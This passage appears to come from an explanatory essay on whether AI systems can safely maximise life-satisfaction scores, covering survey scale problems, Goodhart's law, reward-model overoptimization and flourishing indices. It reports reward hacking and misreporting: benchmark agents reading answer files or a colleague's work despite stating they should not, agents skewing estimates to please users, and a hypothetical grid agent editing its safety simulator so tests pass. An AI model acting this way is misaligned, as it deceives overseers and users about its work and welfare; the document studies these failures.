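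Economists have the direction of most well-established effects right, but the relative sizes of those effects are much less certain. Kaiser and Lepinteur took nine studies that covered both unemployment and income and divided the effect of unemployment by the effect of income. With plausible distortions, the average ratio could lie anywhere between −2 and −5. Because the studies use the logarithm of income, a ratio of −2 means that income would have to be about 7 times as high to make up for losing a job, and a ratio of −5 means nearly 150 times as high.

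A single large dataset gives a narrower range. If the steps on the satisfaction scale are assumed to be equal, data from 1.2 million American interviews imply that a person on the median income of $54,000 would need another $226,000 a year to offset unemployment. Allowing for plausible differences in the size of the steps gives a range of $186,000 to $312,000. This range shows how much the estimate depends on the spacing of the scale. None of these figures reliably measures how much money would make up for unemployment, because people with different incomes also differ in many other ways.

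### When the scale itself moves

In 2023, during the Russian invasion, Ukrainians placed themselves on about the same step of the ladder, on average, as in 2018. Prati and Senik think that the ladder had moved. They write a person's answer as

answer = (satisfaction − k) / d

where k is how far the bottom of the scale has risen since some starting date and d is how much the scale has stretched. Someone with a satisfaction of 8 reports 7.3 if the scale has stretched by a tenth, and 6 if it has shifted up by two steps. War would do the opposite, since both the best and the worst lives that people can imagine get worse. Prati and Senik call such changes *rescaling*.

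Researchers can detect a change in how people use the satisfaction scale by comparing two reports of the same period. In 2023 Gallup also asked Ukrainians which step they had stood on five years earlier, and their answers were well above the actual answers from 2018. If people remember their past satisfaction correctly but report it on their present scale, the same step meant less satisfaction in 2023 than in 2018. With this correction, Ukrainians' satisfaction fell by almost two steps over the period. Similarly, reported satisfaction held up in Germany and France during the pandemic in 2020, but people later remembered the year as a bad one.

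The correction has the opposite effect for the United States. Between 1959 and 2008, income per head almost tripled while reported satisfaction barely moved. Prati and Senik calculate that real satisfaction grew by a factor of about 2.5, to 17.2 on the ten-step ladder of 1959, if the scale only stretches, and roughly doubled if the scale only shifts.

This relies heavily on memory. To estimate the error in recall, the researchers asked 1,647 Americans where they had stood on the ladder two weeks earlier. On average, people placed their past selves 0.12 points too low, and the researchers assume that the error is the same after five years. They support this assumption with a test in which people recalled their income equally well after one year and after two, but remembering income is quite different from remembering satisfaction. Ukrainians under bombardment, for example, might well remember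 peacetime as better than it felt at the time.

The corrected index also agrees better than raw scores with people's own view of whether they have become more satisfied (correlations of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.34). This is weaker evidence for the index than it seems, because if the scale only shifts, the yearly change in the index is today's answer minus today's memory of last year, plus a constant. That change is bound to agree with another question in the same interview that asks for the same comparison.

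A rival explanation is that people keep using the scale in the same way but their satisfaction adapts, so that those who grow richer want more and end up no more satisfied. Prati and Senik concede that nobody has yet separated the two explanations, and they suspect that both are partly true. The contented poor man, for example, may have become satisfied with very little, or he may be dissatisfied and now use 7 to mean a lower level of satisfaction. On a life-satisfaction theory, he is doing well in the first case and badly in the second, but he gives the same survey answer in both.

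### How close to comparable are the scales?

Michael Plant, a philosopher at Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, has given the most careful defence of taking satisfaction ratings more or less at face value. He assumes that people who answer a survey want to be understood. They can't agree beforehand on what a 7 means, so they choose the meaning they expect others to choose, much as strangers who have to meet in New York without contacting each other pick noon at Grand Central Station. He argues that the obvious choice is to treat the scale as equal steps between the lowest and highest levels of satisfaction that occur in real life. People will differ a little about where those limits lie, but if the differences are random, they cancel out in large samples.

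Plant claims that the scales are comparable enough that plausible errors would overturn at most a few practical conclusions. In one study, people's ratings of their own height correlated at 0.8 with their measured height, and the relationship was nearly linear. In another, adjusting for national differences in scale use moved Denmark from first place in Europe to third. But the adjustment changed the typical country's score by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, far less than the gap between Denmark and Rwanda or Lesotho.

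Newer results support him on equal steps, but only for the direction of effects. They don't support his wider conclusion, because one practical conclusion, the rate at which income makes up for unemployment, changes a great deal. On differences between people, the calibration questions suggest that he is roughly right about averages and wrong about individuals. His argument also assumes that people answer in order to be understood, but they have a reason to answer differently once their answers decide what they will get.

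Plant's case is weakest on changes over time. Reported satisfaction recovers after a bereavement but only partly after the loss of a job, and Plant argues that if people generally changed how they used the scale after an event, it should recover after every event. But different events could change people's use of the scale by different amounts. A war also shifts everyone's scale in the same direction at once, and a larger sample would not remove that error.

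Some of the best evidence comes from asking people how they chose their satisfaction rating. *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* reports interviews with 100 British residents. Many never use the top of the scale, and major shocks seem to change what the numbers mean to them. They also rarely describe the steps between points on their scale as equal. An early draft of the study, by Fabian and colleagues, describes 30- to 60-minute conversations in which people thought aloud and interviewers questioned their reasoning. The draft also reports that older people are more likely to rate how their lives have gone than how they are going.

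The interviews seem to conflict with the slider test, in which over a third of people said they had wanted equal gaps. Perhaps people give a tidy answer when shown sliders, even though they weren't thinking about equal gaps when they made the original rating, or perhaps they use nearly equal steps without thinking of them that way. People's avoidance of the top of the scale is more worrying for anyone who wants to maximise the score. Fabian and colleagues cite research in which Japanese respondents' desired level averaged 8.3. A machine that pushed such people towards 10 would be aiming higher than they wanted.

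### Reading faces instead

Hibbard's recogniser would have avoided number scales by reading faces, which would be feasible if each basic emotion had its own expression. Psychologists long assumed this, but Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues challenged it in a 2019 review. They found that people scowl in only about 30% of the situations that make them angry, and that they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. People also smile out of politeness and embarrassment.

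Later work gives more support to the idea that faces carry information, but not to the idea that they reveal how someone feels. Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to classify expressions in six million videos from 144 countries. Certain expressions tended to appear in certain settings, such as weddings or sporting events, and about 70% of these associations held across world regions. However, the network had learned from people's judgements of what faces seem to express. Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies that had also asked people what they felt, and found an average correlation of only 0.30 between the intensity of an emotion and the expression that theory predicts for it. Software that tracks facial muscles more precisely can't strengthen the link between expression and feeling.

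Bodily signals such as sweating and a fast heartbeat indicate arousal, which rises in both delight and terror. To turn these signals into a satisfaction score, engineers would have to calibrate them against people's own reports, which would bring back all the problems of the 0 to 10 scale.

Behaviour is harder to fake than a rating, but it shows what people choose, which is not always what satisfies them. Prati and Senik cite a study in which people chose the option they expected to make them happiest only about 80% of the time. The addict in Parfit's thought experiment would take his injection every morning, even though it gives him no pleasure. A chatbot's users may also return daily for reasons that have little to do with how well it serves them.

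### Large effects and exact trade-offs

Present measures are good enough to detect large effects. In the studies that Kaiser and Lepinteur compared, unemployment was associated with a drop of about 0.39 standard deviations in satisfaction, and the association stayed negative under any plausible spacing of the numbers assigned to survey answers. A government can reasonably use such results to decide which problems deserve attention, and a company can use them to notice that a product is making many people miserable.

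Experiments make the measures more useful. If the assistant's company gives two versions to a million randomly chosen users each, harsh and lenient graders will be almost equally common in both groups, and even a difference of a twentieth of a point will be detectable. But random assignment only balances the rating habits that people start with. If one version teaches its users to expect less from life, their answers may rise because the top of the scale now stands for a less satisfying life than it did before.

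To serve as an objective, a satisfaction score must also show how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. Adding scores across people requires a way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. The instruments measure these quantities worst. A human adviser can limit recommendations to policies that come out ahead under every plausible reading of the scale. In the American data, a scheme that kept someone in work for $100,000 a year would pass that test, taking the estimates at face value. At $250,000 a year, the answer would depend on how far apart people imagine the numbers on the scale to be.

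## Why does an accurate measure fail when it is maximised?

Survey researchers test a satisfaction measure on the lives people already lead. If its scores track other signs of how those people are doing, the measure is accurate in the ordinary sense. But an optimiser picks the actions with the highest scores, and an action can score highly because it does people good, because the measure overestimates its benefit, or both. These errors matter more as the optimiser searches harder.

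In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is too vague to guide the use of satisfaction scores, because it doesn't specify how far a measure can be optimised before it fails, or whether the result is useless or harmful. Later researchers have separated the mechanisms behind the law and proved theorems about some of them.

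### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can fail when it is maximised. In *regressional* Goodhart, any search for high scores selects for lucky errors as well as real quality. Suppose the assistant's company tests 1,000 versions of the assistant on a few hundred users each and keeps the one with the highest average rating. The winner is probably good, but it probably also drew unusually generous users, so its average will drop when everyone starts using it.

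*Extremal* Goodhart arises when the highest scores occur in circumstances unlike those in which anyone checked the measure. Useful replies tend to be warm and confident, so a reward model may learn to score warmth and confidence highly. This does little harm among ordinary replies, but the highest-scoring reply may contain almost nothing else. The relationship between ratings and welfare can also change. Ratings might track welfare well among people who consult the assistant twice a week, but badly among people who have come to rely on it for all their company.

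*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone acts on the evidence of success instead of its cause. Users often thank an assistant after it helps them, so thanks are a sign of help. An assistant that learns to prompt users for thanks will get more of them without helping anyone more. The machine in *Magical Categories* that fixes people's faces in a permanent smile is an extreme case, because it sets the measure directly.

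*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. If the assistant recommends hotels based on their guests' satisfaction ratings, a hotel can offer a discount to every guest who gives it a 10.

The regressional kind affects every inexact measure but is usually mild. The extremal kind is more dangerous because it is harder to see coming. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between them to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that a system's behaviour can change sharply as it becomes more powerful. Even if a company's ratings track welfare for years, the company may learn little about what will happen when the assistant is much more capable.

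### The best of a thousand options

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose each option has a true welfare W and a measured score M = W + E, where E is the error. W and E are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An optimiser picks the option with the highest M out of 1,000.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring option scores about 4.6. Since W and E vary equally, each contributes half of that on average, and the option's true welfare is about 2.3. An optimiser that selected on W directly would have found an option worth about 3.2.

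Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both quantities follow bell curves with a mean of 0, the expected welfare of an option with score M is

M × Var(W) / (Var(W) + Var(E))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Answers to the life-satisfaction question correlated at 0.59 over two weeks. If the temporary part of an answer behaved like E, about 59% of a high scorer's lead over the average would be lasting and the rest would be passing mood or chance.

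So far, the score exaggerates the welfare of the top-scoring option, but a higher score still means higher expected welfare, so searching through more options still helps. Among a million options, the top-scoring one would score about 6.9 and have a welfare of about 3.4.

Now suppose that only the shape of the error changes, so that the chance of an error larger than x, in either direction, is 1/(1 + x)². Half of these errors are smaller than 0.41, compared with 0.67 for the bell curve, so this measure is more accurate on a typical option. But it occasionally makes very large errors. Among 1,000 options, about four will have scores more than 10 points too high. The winner's error will typically be around 26, while its true welfare will average only about 0.1. With a million options, the winner's welfare averages about 0.004, hardly better than choosing at random.

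The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high total. When W and E both follow bell curves, an option with both at 2.3 is about 200 times as likely as one with W at 0 and E at 4.6, so high scorers tend to have some of each. With the second kind of error, one very large error is far more likely than an option with outstanding welfare. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

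*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result about an optimiser that accepts any option scoring above a threshold, as that threshold rises. If the measure's error is independent of welfare and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected welfare of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options. If the error's tail is light enough and welfare has no upper limit, expected welfare instead rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the error is decisive. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

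"Catastrophic" is a misleading name for the result. In the comments on *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic*, a blog post that grew into the paper by Kwa and colleagues, one reader objected that the average is where everybody started. The reply was that the word alludes to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one, and that expected welfare cannot fall below the average as long as error and welfare are independent. On this model, the company wastes its effort but doesn't leave its users worse off.

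The weak point of the reassuring result is its assumption that errors are independent of welfare. Another reader of the post observed that smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy humans, but indicate nothing in a world with more replicas of humans than humans. Such errors do not resemble random noise. Kwa and colleagues also show how fragile the result is with an example in which welfare follows a standard bell curve. The measure is exact for options whose welfare is more than 1 from the average, and has errors with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. It is right on average at every level of welfare, and its errors have light tails. Yet it fails as an objective, because the very highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors. The measure is exact for excellent options, so it never overrates them.

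For satisfaction, the dependence between error and welfare can be worse than this. Falsely reassuring the user about the mole both raises his rating and lowers his welfare, so an optimiser that searches for errors of this sort is searching for actions that harm him.

### What the measure leaves out

An objective can also cause harm even if it correctly measures everything it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a world with L attributes and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. A person wants more of every attribute, but resources are limited.

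Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of these four values. To represent users' finite attention, the model limits the sum of the squares of the four values to at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the objective includes only revenue and engagement.

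Suppose the platform starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and about 6.8 each of diversity and well-being, a total of about 17.6, and that none of the four can fall below 0. The optimiser shifts attention evenly towards revenue and engagement, which are all it can score. Welfare rises for about the first half of this shift, as the designers hoped, and reaches its maximum of 20 when all four stand at 5. The score keeps rising until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and diversity and well-being have both fallen to 0, which leaves a total of 14.1. This is below the starting total, so the designers would have been better off never switching the optimiser on.

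The general theorem has a worse result, because it covers cases in which the omitted goods can fall much further. It shows that optimising any incomplete objective, by any method, eventually drives welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is the case if, for example, each good becomes less valuable or takes more resources to increase as it grows. Second, at least one omitted good must be able to fall low enough.

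One commentator on the blog post called the result unsurprising and perhaps misleading, since the model assumes that every gain requires a loss elsewhere and so rules out improvements that help in every respect. That is a reasonable complaint about weak optimisers, because curing an illness is an improvement on every theory of welfare and there is plenty of illness left to cure. But a powerful optimiser would use up such improvements and then continue. A satisfaction score that leaves out honesty or independence is safe to maximise only while the easiest way to please people is also good for them.

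### The rise and fall of a reward model's score

Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in language models. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of people. They called this the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

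They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n replies and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that it produces high-scoring replies. To express how far either method had moved the model's replies from where they started, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is

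KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. Writing d for the square root of KL and R for the improvement in the gold score, they found that the results fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α represents how quickly optimisation at first improves what the proxy is meant to measure, and β how quickly the proxy's faults reduce that gain.

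In the first formula, R peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 replies. Choosing the reply the proxy rates highest out of four would bring nearly two-thirds of the greatest possible gain, but choosing it out of 24 million would bring none. For reinforcement learning, R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

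The researchers chose the first formula using data from up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data improved the gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The researchers were surprised that a larger language model did not exploit the proxy any faster than a smaller one.

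These models are several generations old, and the gold model was only a stand-in for people, with blind spots that the smaller proxy models may have shared. The curves therefore can't be used to estimate how much optimisation a current assistant can withstand. Their shape is more informative than the numbers. If the proxy's only flaw had been independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would have kept rising, so such noise can't be the full explanation.

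Kwa and colleagues later examined two open reward models, scoring 30,000 random strings with each and 16,000 generated replies with the larger. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search for strings with extreme scores also found nothing dramatic, though such a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible strings. They therefore think the decline that Gao and colleagues saw probably came from dependence between error and quality, meaning that replies that score too high tend to be bad.

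### How much would the designers have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information it would take to improve the measure until no harmful loophole remains. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, as a satisfaction score does, and an agent that knows how the world works and maximises its objective perfectly.

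One illustration is an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and loses points for power cuts and failed safety simulations. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Engineers can penalise this trick once they notice it, but there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

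Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the information needed:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r* | The true reward, a number from −1 to 1 for how good each outcome really is |
| r̂ | The proxy reward, which the agent maximises |
| I(r*; r̂) | The number of bits of information about r* that r̂ contains |
| p | The attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the ways the world might be |
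| V† | The safety threshold. An average true reward below this counts as a catastrophe |
| V̄ | The average true reward if the agent maximised the best objective that contains no information about r* or about the world |
| σ̄ | The standard deviation of the true reward in that case |
| D(x ‖ y) | x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y)), the cost in bits of raising a chance of success from y to x |

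The theorem applies to any safe proxy, meaning one for which an agent maximising it achieves an average true reward of at least V†. It assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that they are independent of which outcomes are attainable.

V̄ + σ̄/2 is a baseline for how badly things go when a capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal, and Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to zero. Catastrophe in their model comes from the agent's competence. A robot whose controlling network is untrained will fall over and lie there, useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal.

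A simplified case shows why the theorem holds. In it, every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0, and safe outcomes are rare. Each outcome has a random label from 1 to L, where L = 1/p. Only outcomes with one particular label will be attainable, and the designers do not know which label when they write the objective. The agent learns the label and picks the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest.

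The designers must therefore make the top-ranked outcome safe under every label, or under enough labels to meet the threshold. Without any information, the top-ranked outcome under a given label is no more likely to be safe than an outcome chosen at random. Raising that chance to V† takes at least D bits. Because the rewards are independent, specifying outcomes under one label doesn't help with another, so the designers need at least L × D bits in total. Concentrating on a few labels doesn't reduce this total, because each equal increase in the chance of safety under a label takes more bits than the one before.

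Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

and a million times that is about 2.3 million bits. With a baseline of 0.001 the bound grows to 4.0 million bits, and with a baseline of one in a million to 9.0 million. Each tenfold reduction in the baseline adds about 1.7 million bits, but each tenfold reduction in attainability multiplies the whole bound by ten.

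The 2.3 million bits amount to about 290 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. A person who chooses between two replies supplies at most one bit, so a company relying on such choices alone would need at least 2.3 million of them, which an assistant with ten million users could collect in a day. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the grid agent might take terabytes, and that millions or billions of outcomes would need specifying. But the formula counts only the information needed to find some safe outcome, which is far less than describing one exactly would take unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. With a threshold of 0.5, D would reach a terabyte only if the baseline were about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

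### Does learning from one case help with the next?

The assumption of independent rewards is also unrealistic, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. It implies that designers who discovered how bad it is to drug Ana into contentment would learn nothing about drugging Ben. In practice, both people and reward models constantly generalise from one case to another.

Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into cells. True rewards are the same within a cell and independent between cells, so one example gives the true reward of every outcome in its cell. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. If an agent could reach some cell with probability one in ten, and the other numbers stayed as above, the bound would fall from 2.3 million bits to 23.

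Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalisation will help so much. They consider a world without chance and assume that similar outcomes are attainable under the same conditions. In the extreme case, either all the outcomes in a cell are attainable or none are. Reaching the cell is then no easier than reaching any single outcome in it, and the bound does not shrink.

That supposition is hard to accept for human welfare. Ana could be healthy, free and surrounded by friends in many different ways, and a drought or an election that rules out some of them seldom rules out all. Outcomes that are equally good for her can face different obstacles, so there is a better chance of reaching one when the outcomes in a cell are more varied.

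Designers also have sources of information other than ratings. Language models learn a great deal about what people value from their training text, and whatever part of that reaches the objective counts towards the required bits. But reaching the bound does not make an objective safe, because an objective could contain far more information than the theorem requires and still rank the wrong outcome highest.

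Marklund and colleagues explain why loopholes are hard to close in advance. An objective has to give good results in every situation the agent might face, including those nobody foresaw. They do not show that closing the loopholes is impractical, because that depends on how well judgements generalise, and their two theorems cover only very simple patterns of generalisation. Their argument also applies only to an objective that stays fixed after the agent starts learning about the world.

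### A moderate amount of optimisation

The same paper contains a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. Let P₀ be an even mixture of the best policies available to someone with no information about the true reward or the world. A restrained agent chooses the mixture of policies P that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where KL(P ‖ P₀) is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here a penalty for departing from P₀, and λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent behaves like an uninformed one. As λ grows, it comes closer to full maximisation.

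By Theorem 3, however tightly the information in the proxy is limited, there is some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero that let the agent do better than the uninformed policies. This requires only that some of the uninformed policies might turn out better than others. Even a very crude measure of satisfaction can therefore help a system that optimises it only weakly.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable pair exists. It does not show which λ is right, whether the improvement will be large, or whether a company's existing proxy is suitable. Gao and colleagues could find the peak of their curve because they had a gold model to consult, but a company that could measure its users' true welfare that well would not need a proxy.

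### Do current systems exploit the gaps?

The most direct recent evidence comes from tests of whether AI agents cheat when given the chance. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents assignments in ten categories, including mathematics, protein design and board games. In nearly every category, the researchers made it clear from the context that they expected honest work, left a clue to a shortcut, and counted how often the agent tried to take it. In one assignment, the agent had to use what a photograph showed to work out where it was taken, and the image's metadata pointed to a file with the coordinates. An agent that noticed the clue was counted as cheating only if it read the file.

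Overall rates ranged from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 located a colleague's submission after seven of its own designs were rejected. It wrote that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look, then opened the file in its next step. An agent can evidently represent what people expect of it and still act against those expectations, which supports the standard reply to Loosemore.

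One category is closely related to satisfaction. The researchers asked each agent for the probability of an uncertain event, with and without telling it what the user believed or had invested in. They scored how far the estimate moved in the user's favour, with 100 as the largest possible shift. The scores ran from 9 to 35, so every agent skewed its estimates to some degree.

On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than their successors. They found fewer of the planted clues and acted on a smaller share of those they found. This fits the theory that more capable optimisers find more gaps, but the models also differ in their training, so the comparison cannot show whether capability caused the difference.

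The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, cheated in 41.6% of cases when run with Meta's own software and in 96.6% when run with a general-purpose alternative. Explicitly telling agents to do their own work usually reduced cheating without ending it, though one model cheated more. Phan and colleagues warn that a low rate shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planned.

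Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate was 0% in five of the ten categories, which suggests that developers can do much to reduce cheating, but its rate in mathematics was 62%. None of the nine agents was maximising human satisfaction, but the tests show that widely used agents often notice a gap between the score and the task, and that many of them exploit it.

### When imperfect objectives work

It can still make sense to optimise an imperfect measure. Schools teach towards exams, firms pursue profit, and companies train chatbots on approval ratings, and the results are often much better than if they had aimed at nothing. Every objective anyone has ever used was imperfect, so a theory that predicted disaster each time would be wrong.

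The theory does not predict that maximising an imperfect measure always makes things worse. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose before it fell. When errors are independent and light-tailed, even unlimited optimisation keeps improving the true outcome. The recommendation platform improved until it had taken too much from the goods its objective omitted. Imperfect objectives work well when the optimiser stays among actions similar to those used to check the measure, when the measure's mistakes are not themselves harmful, and when pursuing the score does not use up something valuable that the score leaves out. It also helps greatly if people can see the results and change the objective. Exams and profits work as well as they do partly because teachers and managers have other aims besides the score, and because inspectors, courts and customers stop some of the worst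 ways of raising it.

Good results under those conditions are weak evidence of what would happen without them. Developers commonly penalise a chatbot for straying too far from its original behaviour, but Kwa and colleagues conclude that this penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked so far. It is hard to tell how much further a method can be pushed if nobody knows exactly why it works.

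An assistant that only picks the best of four drafts meets the conditions fairly well, since the worst likely result is that the user gets the most flattering one. An assistant that plans years of conversations to raise its users' ratings does not meet them, because it would be choosing among situations in which nobody has ever compared the ratings with welfare, and a plan that made people easier to please would score well.

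## Can many measures and many people be combined into one safe score?

One problem with a satisfaction score is that it leaves out things that matter. Designers could add health, friendship and income to the score, or check several reward models against one another. They must also combine the scores of millions of people. Combining removes some errors, but designers have to choose the weights and decide who counts, and an optimiser will exploit any mistakes in those choices.

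### Six dimensions and a weighted sum

One ambitious proposal, *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026), divides flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. It would measure each with surveys and with records, such as sickness absence or air quality. Records arrive faster than survey answers but can be ambiguous. If more people use mental-health services, for example, distress may have risen or help may have become easier to get.

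The overall flourishing score is a weighted sum:

F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

The six terms follow the order above, and the weights, which add up to 1, represent a society's priorities. A companion formula adds up individuals' flourishing and can give some people extra weight. Ruan and colleagues then suggest putting F into the objective of an AI system:

R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is profit, engagement or output, and α and β set the relative importance of the two parts. Ruan and colleagues expect β to approach 1 as AI makes goods abundant.

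The weights in a formula like this are exchange rates. If all six are equal, a gain of 3 points in financial well-being makes up for a loss of 3 points in relationships, however bad the relationships already are. Ruan and colleagues recognise this danger and would normally approve an AI project only if it meets five conditions. It must improve flourishing overall compared with not doing it, keep every important dimension above an agreed threshold, and impose no unacceptable loss on any affected group. The result must also hold when the weights and assumptions change, and there must be no better feasible alternative.

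They illustrate this with an imaginary company that uses AI to redesign about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but the workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning. The project would count as a success in an ordinary business case, but under the five conditions it would be sent back for redesign.

These conditions are sensible, but they are not in the formula for R. People apply them to a project separately, so a system that maximised R would have no reason to respect them. Ruan and colleagues want flourishing built into the objectives of AI systems. Yet they also deny that their measure is a "ready-made universal reward function" and say it should not operate as "an autonomous scalar objective", a position that is easier to defend than the formula.

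### Protecting the weakest dimension

Another way to limit trade-offs is to change how the dimensions combine. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) does this in its Flourishing AI Benchmark, which grades chatbots' answers, not their effects on users' lives. The benchmark has 1,229 questions on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some have a correct answer, and language models acting as experts grade the rest. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores (the seventh root of their product).

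Suppose a woman scores 9 for health, 9 for income and 1 for friendship, while someone else scores 6 on all three. Her arithmetic mean is 6.3, which is higher than the other person's 6. Her geometric mean is only 4.3, because the single low score sharply lowers the product.

The penalty is often mild. OpenAI's o3 scored 43 on faith but still ranked first of the 28 models, with 72 out of 100 overall. An ordinary average would have given it about 73.

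The choice of dimensions can matter more. Hilliard and colleagues added faith to six dimensions from Tyler VanderWeele's research at Harvard, although VanderWeele treats religious community as a route to flourishing, not a component of it. Ruan and colleagues include the planet but have no separate dimension for character. Dropping character from Hilliard and colleagues' benchmark would raise OpenAI's o3-mini from 61 to about 64 and lower Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from 63 to about 61, reversing their order. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) keeps its list of dimensions open to revision, partly because ideas of flourishing differ between cultures. Researchers can rerun a benchmark with a new list, but a system already acting on an objective needs some list in the meantime.

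Geometric means also need a meaningful zero, which satisfaction scales lack. Scores of 9, 9 and 1 have a lower geometric mean than three scores of 4.5. If the same survey numbered its answers from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, the first set would become 10, 10 and 2, the second would become three scores of 5.5, and the first would have the higher geometric mean.

A more serious problem appears when the optimiser can influence the readings. Suppose it falsely raises the woman's friendship reading from 1 to 4, perhaps by asking her about her friends just after a birthday party. Her geometric mean rises from 4.3 to 6.9, so she seems better off than the person with three 6s. Falsely raising her health from 9 to 10 would have added less than 0.2. With an arithmetic mean, a false point raises the score by the same amount whichever reading the optimiser adds it to.

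The geometric mean therefore steers effort towards the weakest dimension. This works as intended as long as helping people make friends, for example, is easier than inflating their friendship score. But friendship and meaning are harder to measure than income, so the weakest score may also be one of the easiest to inflate. A threshold adds to the temptation to inflate scores that fall just below it. If every dimension must reach 4, a project whose lowest score is 3.9 can pass by inflating that score by 0.1.

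### When the judges share a mistake

Developers can also use several measures of the same thing. If five reward models grade each reply and only one has a weakness for flattery, the other four will pull the average down. This works less well if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth:

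effective judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula assumes that the judges' errors are equally large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

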